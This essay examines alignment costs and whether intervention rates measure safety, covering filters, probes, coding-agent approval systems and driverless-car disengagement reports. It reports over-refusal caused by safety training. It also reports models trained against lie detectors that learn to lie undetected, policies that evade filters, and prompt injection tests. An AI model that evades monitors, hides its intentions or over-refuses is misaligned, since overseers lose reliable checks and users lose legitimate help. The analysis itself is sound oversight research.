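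The result is also sensitive to how much ability the model loses in training. In the tests described earlier, Zhao and colleagues' extra safety stage lowered ability by 0.2 points, and SAVeR² lowered it by 0.7. With those losses, training would cost \$400 and \$900 in total. The first total is much lower than in the 8% case, and the second is the same.

Training can also teach a model to refuse harmless requests, and $d$ has to include those refusals. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on difficult harmful prompts cut successful attacks from 11.5% to between 2% and 3%, but raised refusals of plain harmless prompts from 4.5% to at least 32%. At 80 points per refusal, that increase is an average loss of at least 22 points, far more than in either runtime case. The training data contained no harmless examples to counteract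 the effect, so this loss is avoidable.

Training can also increase computing at runtime. In Li and Zhao's agent tests, Llama 3 averaged 5.32 steps per task before defence training and 7.78 after training with SecAlign, an earlier defence than Meta SecAlign. Agents that refused or failed at a step tended to retry and fail again until they ran out of steps. If every step takes the same amount of computing, that is an increase of 46% per task, compared with the 1% assumed for the classifier.

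### Who pays

Two systems with the same average alignment tax can affect individual users very differently. Suppose training lowers performance by 0.8 points for every user, while a classifier reroutes 8% of requests and lowers performance on those by 10 points. If a tenth of users send all the rerouted requests, and every user sends the same total number of requests, the classifier reroutes 80% of that group's requests. Those users lose 8 points on average, and everyone else loses nothing.

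It is hard to say in general which is fairer. Few people would notice a loss of 0.8 points, whereas a virologist who loses most of a model's advantage has little reason to pay for the model. Each point is therefore worth more to people who lose many, so the single value $v$ in the calculation understates the harm of concentrating the loss. But concentrating it also spares nine users in ten a loss that protects nobody in their field. The concentration is also partly intended, because the fields with the most flagged requests tend to be the ones where misuse would do the most harm.

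Safety training also affects some users more than others. One defence that Li and Zhao tested made a model refuse most harmless technical texts about security, although the model still completed most everyday tasks. Its alignment tax would be much higher for a software engineer than for a travel agent. Unlike trained refusals, a classifier is easy to switch off for vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

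Average scores hide both kinds of concentration. If biology makes up 1% of a test and a safeguard lowers biology scores by 40 points, the overall score falls by only 0.4. Testers can avoid this by reporting the share of users who lose more than a stated amount and the loss in each field, with enough questions per field to measure it. Someone choosing a model for one kind of work needs the figure for that work.

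### How fast each approach can be corrected

Developers can update a runtime mechanism without changing the main model, as Anthropic did within weeks for Fable 5. Changing a threshold is even quicker. Google's trained defence against hidden instructions, by contrast, came with a new generation of Gemini.

When developers retrain a model, checking it may take longer than the computing. *GR-SAP* (2026) describes a method that generates safety training data for a model in about 13 minutes on one H100, a high-end AI processor, and developers can reuse the data for later fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues' safety fine-tuning was just as quick, but it roughly halved one model's reasoning accuracy. Developers have to check for such damage across everything the model does, and start again if they find it.

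A runtime mechanism is easy to correct only if the mistake is in a part developers can adjust. In *ALIGNBEAM*, a small helper model influences the main model's first words. Developers can change some settings without retraining, but the system inherits the helper's excessive caution. With Llama 3.1 8B, it refused about 40% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Reducing that rate would probably require a better helper.

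Fast correction matters most when the threat or the rules are changing. The break-even formula leaves out this advantage of runtime enforcement because it assumes that $f$ and $d$ stay fixed. If a new attack appears every month and retraining takes three months, the trained defence will always be out of date.

### Released weights and missing fallbacks

Publishing a model's weights rules out relying on runtime enforcement, however small its overhead, because anyone who runs the model can leave out the classifier. Trained refusals remain in the weights, so they still work against people who use the model as it is, but they offer much less protection against people willing to modify it. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on a very small number of harmful examples removed most of the refusals from several open models.

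The position is reversed for a company that builds a product on someone else's closed model. It can't retrain the model, so a runtime check may be its only option. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) makes this argument for filters, noting that one filter can protect any model. It also says that training a model to be both robust and useful is very hard, but concedes that a filter may not protect as well as the best training could. Later results for Meta SecAlign suggest that training against hidden instructions is more practical than the DataFilter paper implies, at least for developers who have the model's weights.

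Runtime enforcement also needs a safe fallback when it blocks an action. A chatbot can usually refuse, but a refusal may be dangerous if the user is asking what to do about an overdose. An agent that has moved half of a company's records to a new database may do more damage by stopping than by finishing. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the runtime controls replaced each blocked command with a fixed placeholder, which may be one reason agents finished so few tasks under Progent.

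A poor fallback makes $L$ large in the break-even formula. If a block loses 500 points because it leaves a customer's data unusable, even one false block in 1,000 requests loses as many points on average as training that loses half a point on every request. Designers can lower $L$ by checking the whole plan before the agent starts, when stopping is still harmless. If problems only become apparent halfway through, the model must have learned to avoid them.

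## What can an intervention rate tell an overseer?

When unsafe actions are rare, most interventions are false blocks, so the intervention rate alone is a poor measure of safety. The rate is more informative when a policy often proposes unsafe actions and the filter is accurate and doesn't change.

### What the rate mixes together

Let $h$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $d$ the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and $b$ the share of harmless requests that it blocks by mistake. The intervention rate is then

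$$I = h\,d + (1-h)\,b$$

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 0.05% of harmless ones. These figures are plausible for a good filter, since Cunningham and colleagues measured a total flag rate of 0.05% on live traffic. In a million requests, the filter blocks 95 harmful ones and 500 harmless ones. The intervention rate is 0.0595%, and only 16% of the interventions are correct.

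Suppose a fault cuts the detection rate by half, to 47.5%. The number of harmful requests that get through rises from 5 per million to more than 52, but the intervention rate only drops to 0.0547%. Chance alone makes a count of about 600 interventions vary by about 24, so an overseer who compares two days of a million requests each could easily miss the change. A rise in false blocks from 0.05% to 0.055% would hide the drop completely.

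Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about software that detects computer intrusions. When attacks are rare, the false alarm rate limits how useful the system can be, and it may have to be as low as 1 in 100,000. In the example above, a rate that low would raise the share of correct interventions from 16% to about 90%.

An intervention rate alone doesn't show an overseer how many interventions were warranted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions in place of the user. About 10% of sessions at the company Gusto include a block, which the post calls "evidence it's doing real work". But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions in tests. At that rate, about 10% of sessions would include a block even if every session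 consisted of 26 harmless actions.

An overseer who knows $d$ and $b$ can work backwards to the share of harmful requests:

$$h = \frac{I-b}{d-b}$$

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates how often users see forbidden content. The team normally reports the uncorrected figure, and corrects it for labelling errors only when they become large enough to matter. The correction works only if both error rates are up to date. In the example, someone who sees the rate fall to 0.0547% and still assumes 95% detection will calculate that harm has halved, when the filter has actually broken.

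The correction cannot help when the rate is zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an automated quality check on an agent that takes food and drink orders. The check flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model that judged quality had recorded a suspected bug in 125. But the check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule, so those records did not affect its results.

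### Why a rate might fall

The most welcome explanation is that the model has become safer. To test this, developers can give the old and new models the same requests, keep the proposed actions from taking effect, and have people label the harmful ones. This comparison doesn't use the filter, so the filter's errors can't affect the result.

The requests may also have become easier. If a company gains a million customers who only want help with spreadsheets, its intervention rate will fall even though the model and filter are the same. Running a fixed set of old requests through the current system will show this, because the rate on those requests won't have changed.

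A third possibility is that the filter has become weaker or that someone has retuned it, as Anthropic did when it cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85%. A filter that reads a model's activations can also behave differently after developers update the model, even if nobody changes the filter. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the underlying models. Across 18 such comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten, once from 1.01% to 15.12%, and fell by at least half in one.

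The usual accuracy check, AUC, would have missed all of this. It measures how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, and it never moved by more than 0.0058, because an update can shift every score without changing their order. Developers can find the problem by running stored harmless and harmful prompts through the updated system and counting how many of each it flags.

Stored prompts are less useful if the policy has adapted to the filter, because the filter will still catch the old cases whether the policy has learned to act safely or to exploit the filter's mistakes. An overseer can tell which by having people, or a detector that played no part in training, label a sample of the actions the filter passed. If the policy has learned to evade the filter, some of those actions will be harmful.

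When a filter refers suspicious actions to people, the intervention rate can fall because the reviewers have stopped paying attention. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had less reason to be careful than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was promoting the classifier. Still, the decline within sessions is hard to explain except by habit or fatigue.

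A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that doctors dismissed 46% to 96% of computer alerts about prescriptions, and that 29% to 100% of those dismissals were appropriate. Overseers can distinguish good judgement from inattention by planting dangerous cases or having a sample of approvals reviewed again.

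Referring more actions to people can reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and finds that safety peaks when the system refers only some of the actions. This result comes from a model of fatigue, not from tests on people.

### When the rate becomes a target

An overseer can't learn about a system from an intervention rate that was set in advance. In *UOPD* (2026), a teacher model corrects a student agent during training, on a schedule that lowers the intervention rate from 30% to 5%. The rate falls whether or not the student needs less help. Similarly, *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) tests reference rates from 10% down to 0.1% as training settings.

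A probe can flag prompts at a sensible target rate and still miss most harmful ones. Shire and Kim found that resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought false blocks back to 1% after an update. They then replaced 1% of the stored prompts with harmful ones that the probe scored highly. The reset probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts, although it still flagged the intended share of the stored set.

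Management targets create a similar problem. A team asked to reduce interventions can raise the classifier's threshold. In the earlier bell-curve example, raising it from 1.5 to 3.09 cuts interventions by about 98% when harm is rare, but the classifier then misses more than half of harmful requests. If the team is asked for more interventions, it can just as easily block more harmless requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that measures of human oversight are subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

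Training can put even more pressure on the measure, because the algorithm adjusts the model directly to avoid triggering the filter. *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, illustrates the difference with a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Only 10% of the developers' training ideas produce an aligned model. If they throw away every model that fails and try another idea, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned:

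$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.5$$

If they instead train each model to pass, and passing is easy to fake, the chance probably stays near 10%. According to the post, this second figure is a judgement, not a calculation.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that training against a lie detector could produce either honest models or models that lied undetected. The outcome depended partly on how many lies the detector caught and how strongly training kept the model close to its original behaviour. The intervention rate falls in both cases, so an overseer can't tell from the rate which has happened. Developers therefore need at least one detector or set of test cases that they never use for training.

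### Where the rate is good evidence

If the filter's error rates stay constant, the intervention rate tracks unsafe proposals. Any change in $I$ then equals $(d-b)$ times the change in $h$, and for a perfect filter $I$ equals $h$.

False blocks also matter much less when unsafe proposals are common, as they often are early in a robot's training. If a policy proposes something unsafe on 20% of steps, the filter in the first example intervenes on 19% of steps, and 99.8% of its interventions are correct. Halving its detection rate would halve the intervention rate, which an overseer would easily notice. With that filter, correct interventions outnumber false blocks when more than about 1 proposal in 1,900 is unsafe.

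*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) uses the rate this way. Its shield overrides a simulated vehicle's controller only when the proposed action is outside the safe set, so a high rate indicates that the shield and the controller don't match. The paper separately checks that the shield's settings match the environment. Without that check, a high rate could equally mean the shield was out of date. The link Krasowski and colleagues found between low intervention rates and high rewards also came from filters that stayed the same throughout training.

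In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a recovery controller takes over when a robot is in danger of falling. The share of training steps in which it was in control fell to zero for two simulated robots and to about 5% for a third robot, as we would expect if the policies were learning to stay out of danger.

In the same experiment, which robot had the higher intervention rate depends on the unit. Over all of training, the recovery controller was active on 27.6% of steps for the Ant robot and 7.8% for HalfCheetah. But each recovery lasted 159 steps on average for Ant and only 4.9 for HalfCheetah. The controller therefore took over about 1.7 times per 1,000 steps for Ant and 16 times for HalfCheetah, or about nine times as often for HalfCheetah.

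Blocked attempts can also reveal a danger that outcomes don't show. In one set of tests in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 attempted a violation 82% of the time but succeeded only 41% of the time, because outside controls stopped the other attempts. Someone who counted only successful violations would miss half of the attempts. The intervention rate, also 41% here, isn't enough either, because it would be the same for a model that attempted violations 41% of the time and never succeeded.

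Recording which rule caused each intervention can also help. In *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025), one part of the shield protects a physical state such as blood glucose and another enforces a budget. If the budget rule triggers constantly, the policy hasn't learned when to do nothing, but an overseer couldn't tell this from a single combined rate.

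### What to report beside the rate

*Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guardrail for AI agents, points out that block rates do not estimate false blocks or missed harm. Estimating those requires labelled cases. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends reporting any intervention rate with details of the detector and the data used to calibrate it.

| Measure | How to compute it | Main weakness |
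|---|---|---|
| Audit of passed actions | Harmful actions found, divided by the number of randomly sampled actions | Needs a very large sample when harm is rare |
| Planted test cases | Dangerous cases caught, divided by the number planted | Covers only dangers that the testers thought of |
| Share of correct interventions | Interventions that reviewers judge correct, divided by the number reviewed | Doesn't include missed harm |
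| Severity | Average harm grade for samples of blocked and passed actions | Depends on the graders' judgement |
| Size of correction | Average distance between the proposed and executed actions | A small correction can prevent a serious accident |
| Value lost per intervention | Average result of the proposed action minus that of its replacement | Requires running or simulating both |

Planted cases are the quickest way to find the fault in the first example. Of 100 planted harmful requests, the working filter would catch about 95 and the broken one about 47. Testers should report results separately for each kind of harm. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who used control of a model update to weaken a probe's detection of a single category of harm. In three of five attempts on one category, the attack succeeded without triggering either of two routine checks, but testing with labelled harmful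 prompts from every category detected it each time.

Realistic cases are harder to collect than invented ones, and they can give quite different results. The classifier in Anthropic's tests missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for real dangerous actions could be from about 9% to 30%.

The share of correct interventions is also more sensitive to a drop in detection than the intervention rate is. In the first example, it falls from 16% to 8.7% when detection halves, and an overseer could see the difference by reviewing 400 interventions before and after. But it would fall by the same amount if harmful requests became half as common, so the overseer still needs planted cases to tell which has happened.

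Some summary measures don't depend directly on how common harm is. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) uses Youden's J, which is the detection rate minus the false-block rate, $d - b$. In the example, J drops from 0.95 to 0.47. J is much less useful for noticing a change in false blocks. If the false-block rate doubled from 0.05% to 0.1%, J would barely move, although the filter would be stopping almost twice as many requests.

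Anthropic graded the severity of coding sessions from 0 (a harmless and reversible action) to 10 (irreversible damage to a whole company). Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of grade 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. The sample included only flagged sessions, so these rates don't apply to ordinary ones.

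The size of the corrections distinguishes policies that have the same intervention rate. If the safe steering limit is 10°, a policy that keeps proposing 11° needs only slight adjustments, while one that keeps proposing 24° would be dangerous if the filter failed. Value lost per intervention is the mean drop used earlier to calculate the loss from an override. For a chatbot, testers can estimate it by grading the main model's answers to a sample of blocked harmless requests, grading what the users received instead, and averaging the difference.

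### How large an audit has to be

Suppose a share $m$ of the actions that pass the filter are harmful, and an auditor checks $n$ of them at random. The probability of finding no harmful ones is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest value of $m$ that a clean audit leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$m_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

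| Harmful share of passed actions to rule out | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 5 per million, as in the first example | About 599,000 |

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the figure of 2,995 for false alerts and states the conditions under which it holds. The auditor must choose the sample size in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good invalidates the bound. The cases must also be independent. Three thousand actions from thirty long sessions contain much less information than three thousand from separate users.

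A report of zero failures therefore means little unless it gives the number of cases and how the testers chose them. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined such reports from AI developers. OpenAI based one result on repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. Neither count can directly replace $n$ in the formula.

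Auditing each category separately takes more checks. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) divides the 5% risk of error among the groups being audited. With ten categories, an overseer would need 5,296 checks per category, all finding no harm, to be 95% confident that the harmful share is below 0.1% in every category. The total is nearly 53,000 checks.

The required confidence should also depend on how bad a mistake would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who starts from even odds and regards releasing an unsafe model as a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator needs at least 9,204 clean tests if the feared harm rate is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. These are about three times the numbers in the table.

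Auditors can make better use of a limited sample by checking suspicious actions more often. If they sample these at ten times the normal rate, each one counts a tenth as much in the estimate, so the result still represents all the actions. Dobi and colleagues do this with risk scores from other models, and give every item some chance of selection so that the sample can include harm those models miss.

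Auditors' mistakes matter more when harm is this rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content is harmful and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless content as harmful, about half of the apparent violations are false. In the first example, with 5 harmful actions per million, the same labeller would report about 200 false violations for every real one. Experts would therefore have to recheck each apparent violation before the overseer could conclude that the filter was failing.

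## How have intervention rates worked as a measure in practice?

Intervention rates have been a poor guide to safety in practice. California required driverless car companies to report an intervention rate for more than a decade, then dropped the requirement in 2026. The rates that AI companies publish for coding agents depend heavily on when and how the software prompts for approval. Reviewers who object equally often can also differ widely in how often they are right.

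### California's disengagement reports

A *disengagement* happens when a driverless car's automated system switches off or a safety driver takes over. From 2014, companies testing such cars in California had to report their disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every year. Justia's *California Code of Regulations* lists what each entry had to contain, including the type of road, what caused the disengagement, and whether the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated it. Companies also reported their test miles, so readers could calculate the average miles per disengagement.

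Cars with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on California's public roads in the year to November 30, 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The campaign group Consumer Watchdog compiled figures from three companies' reports. In the table below, the disengagement counts for Zoox and Waymo are calculated from the other two columns.

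| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The DMV says the reports are not designed for comparing companies, and there are good reasons not to use them that way. Taken at face value, they would show that Zoox's cars were three times as reliable as Waymo's and 94 times as reliable as Nuro's.

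Each company decided for itself what counted as a disengagement, as the trade publication The Robot Report pointed out. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called the figure "a messy statistic" because different teams reported different things. Suppose two companies have identical cars, but one tells its test drivers to take over whenever they are unsure and the other tells them to wait until a crash looks likely. The cautious company will report more disengagements, even though its testing is safer. A company could also improve its figure by testing on easier roads.

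The reports also left out a lot of driving. They excluded simulations and tests on private roads or in other states, so they did not cover Uber's fatal accident in Arizona in March 2018. They also excluded cars operating under deployment permits, which companies need to offer a service to the public, so a company's most reliable driving could drop out of the figures as its technology matured.

This may explain why Waymo's average miles per disengagement improved so slowly. In 2018, Waymo averaged 11,017 miles and Zoox averaged 1,923, according to The Robot Report. By 2025, Waymo's average had risen by only 75%, while Zoox's had grown more than thirtyfold. Yet by June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 150 million of them in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

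Claims Journal (2020) reported that the companies questioned the value of the data, but added that this was the only standardised measure of the technology available to the US public. The California DMV eventually removed the requirement because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, disengagements "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The DMV made this judgement after companies and others had lobbied for a narrower measure, and the statement doesn't cite a statistical test of whether disengagements predicted crashes.

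### What California counts instead

New rules took effect on April 28, 2026. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out what companies must report under each type of permit:

| Event | Testing with a driver | Testing without a driver | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Within 5 days, then updates and monthly reports | Same | Same |
| Miles travelled | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
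| System failures that made a person take over | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, for cars that rely on a person to take over |
| Cars that became stuck | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |

Since July, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as a priority.

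The system-failure count is the closest replacement for disengagements. It includes a takeover only if a malfunction kept the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving, so precautionary takeovers no longer count. But the company still has to decide which takeovers were precautionary.

Counting hard braking requires less judgement. Braking counts as hard when a car on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour slows by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. This measure also has a weakness, because it includes correct braking, such as braking hard to avoid a child.

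### Crash rates per mile

Crash rates measure harm directly, and they don't depend on how cautious a test driver is. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers on similar roads.

The drawback is that serious crashes are rare. US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule for clean audits in the previous section, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars have a lower death rate. Waymo's total mileage is only slightly above that. Less severe crashes give an answer sooner, but human drivers often don't report them, so the human baseline is uncertain. Zipper (2026) concludes in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that we don't yet know.

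Crash rates are almost no use for a small company because it drives too few miles. If Nuro's cars had one injury crash per million miles, we would expect 0.16 such crashes in its 2025 test miles. Its cars had 244 disengagements over the same distance. Disengagements were attractive as a measure because they were so common. For a company with so few miles, a description of what caused each one may be more useful than the total.

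### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Coding agents raise a similar measurement problem because users can supervise them in more than one way. Claude Code originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Users could turn on automatic approval instead, and they could interrupt the agent at any time.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how both habits change with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

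These trends can have the same cause, though they seem to conflict. A user who approves each step can reject a bad command before it runs and so rarely needs to interrupt, while a user who has turned on automatic approval has to interrupt to stop anything.

The shift toward automatic approval probably doesn't explain the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose experience changed only how often people used automatic approval, from 20% of turns to 40%. For the overall interruption rate to rise from 5% to 9%, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns with automatic approval and only 1% with manual approval. Such a wide gap is hard to believe. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks and have a better sense of when to step in.

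Most interruptions had little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. Anthropic had Claude sort these reasons, and because of privacy, people could not check the underlying conversations.

A rise or fall in the intervention rate also doesn't show whether things are going well. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Among users in general, interruptions rose with experience. Neither result includes a measure of harm. Counting only human interruptions also misses the questions Claude Code stops to ask, which are a useful form of oversight. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask a question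 more often than people interrupted it.

### What approval rates leave out

The 97% approval rate for permission requests is also distorted, because it excludes requests that users have stopped from appearing. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules approved any Python program, which can do nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off.

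Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. This may be partly because people reject plans as a matter of preference, while most commands are routine. Still, the difference suggests that people supervise more actively when they can see what the agent is trying to do.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions this way more often than others. The survey can't show why, but heavy users may both hear of more problems and face more approval requests.

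*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, or 28%. In 31 reports, some of which are also among the 80, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

Whether the 28% shows that automatic approval is more dangerous depends on how common automatic approval is. If a quarter of all sessions ran without checks, as in Claude Code, we would expect a share close to 28% even if automatic approval made no difference. But the two figures come from different groups of users, and people who turn off the checks may choose safer tasks.

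### Replacing permission requests with a classifier

Anthropic responded to careless approval with auto mode, which uses the classifier described in the previous section. The classifier doesn't check file reads or edits to code within the project, and it reviews everything else in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking, so it wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in Anthropic's tests. The second stage reasons about the flagged actions and clears most of them.

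The second stage reduced false blocks to 0.4% but raised the share of real dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a request to tidy up some code doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to allow a dangerous action.

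In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes.

OpenAI introduced a similar system for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, illustrates the system with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what the agent can affect. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

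The intervention rate for this one system could be any of four figures:

| What counts as an intervention | Rate |
|---|---|
| The system reviews an action | 7.2% of actions |
| The reviewer denies a request | 0.97% of reviewed actions |
| The reviewer denies a request | 0.07% of all actions |
| The agent stops to ask a person | 0.03% of all actions |

Trębacz and colleagues use the approval rate to measure how convenient the system is, and test its safety separately. The reviewer correctly denied 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. Real cases may be harder, as they were for Anthropic's classifier. The denial rate also would not rise in two situations that Trębacz and colleagues warn about. A model hiding its intentions could make a dangerous request look harmless, or it could do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

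Attack tests can measure how many attacks a runtime check stops, which approval rates can't, but only if the tests are also run with the check turned off. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try prompt injection on several agents. None of the attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without these checks, 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded, whereas auto mode had almost none to stop. OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the current version may do better.

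### Are people right when they object?

When people do review actions, their accuracy varies greatly with the setting. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, described in the previous section, people rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed an agent's actions through permission requests rejected about 60% of those that went beyond the agent's task. They may have been more alert because each of them saw seven such actions, while each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command.

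That experiment also tested having people write their own permission rules in advance. In the first group of 94 participants, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed actions as they came up. The rule-writers also approved 67% of the overreaching actions that their rules referred back to them. That figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because it leaves out actions the rules had already allowed or blocked.

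Medicine has longer experience with overrides. In the review of prescription alerts mentioned earlier, the share of doctors' overrides that were appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. Two hospitals could therefore both have a 90% override rate even if nearly every override was correct in one and most were wrong in the other.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked 400 people over seven months, through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code.

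Yu and colleagues think the reviewers were probably becoming less careful. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. But better agents could also explain the pattern, since good code needs fewer comments and deserves more approvals. Approvals rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the calendar date, which is evidence against that explanation, although the two are hard to separate because both increase with every review. The study didn't measure code quality, so it is unclear whether the extra approvals were mistakes. Comparing them with bugs found later would help.

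Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals. They also suggest showing reviewers their own approval trends beside data on later defects, which would make the approval rate more informative.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, notice when it isn't working properly, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article also mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

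It sets no minimum or target intervention rate. An overseer who never overrides the system could comply, as long as they can recognise an error and act on it. A high override rate wouldn't prove compliance, since the overrides might be wrong.

The article comes closest to requiring approval of individual decisions in its rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. For other high-risk systems, the required oversight depends on the risks, the context and how independently the system operates.

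This flexibility allows the kind of supervision that Anthropic favours. In its February 2026 research, the company argued against rules that make people approve every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but the evidence on careless approval supports its point. A developer that relies on people to step in when needed would still have to show that those people can recognise a problem in time to stop it.
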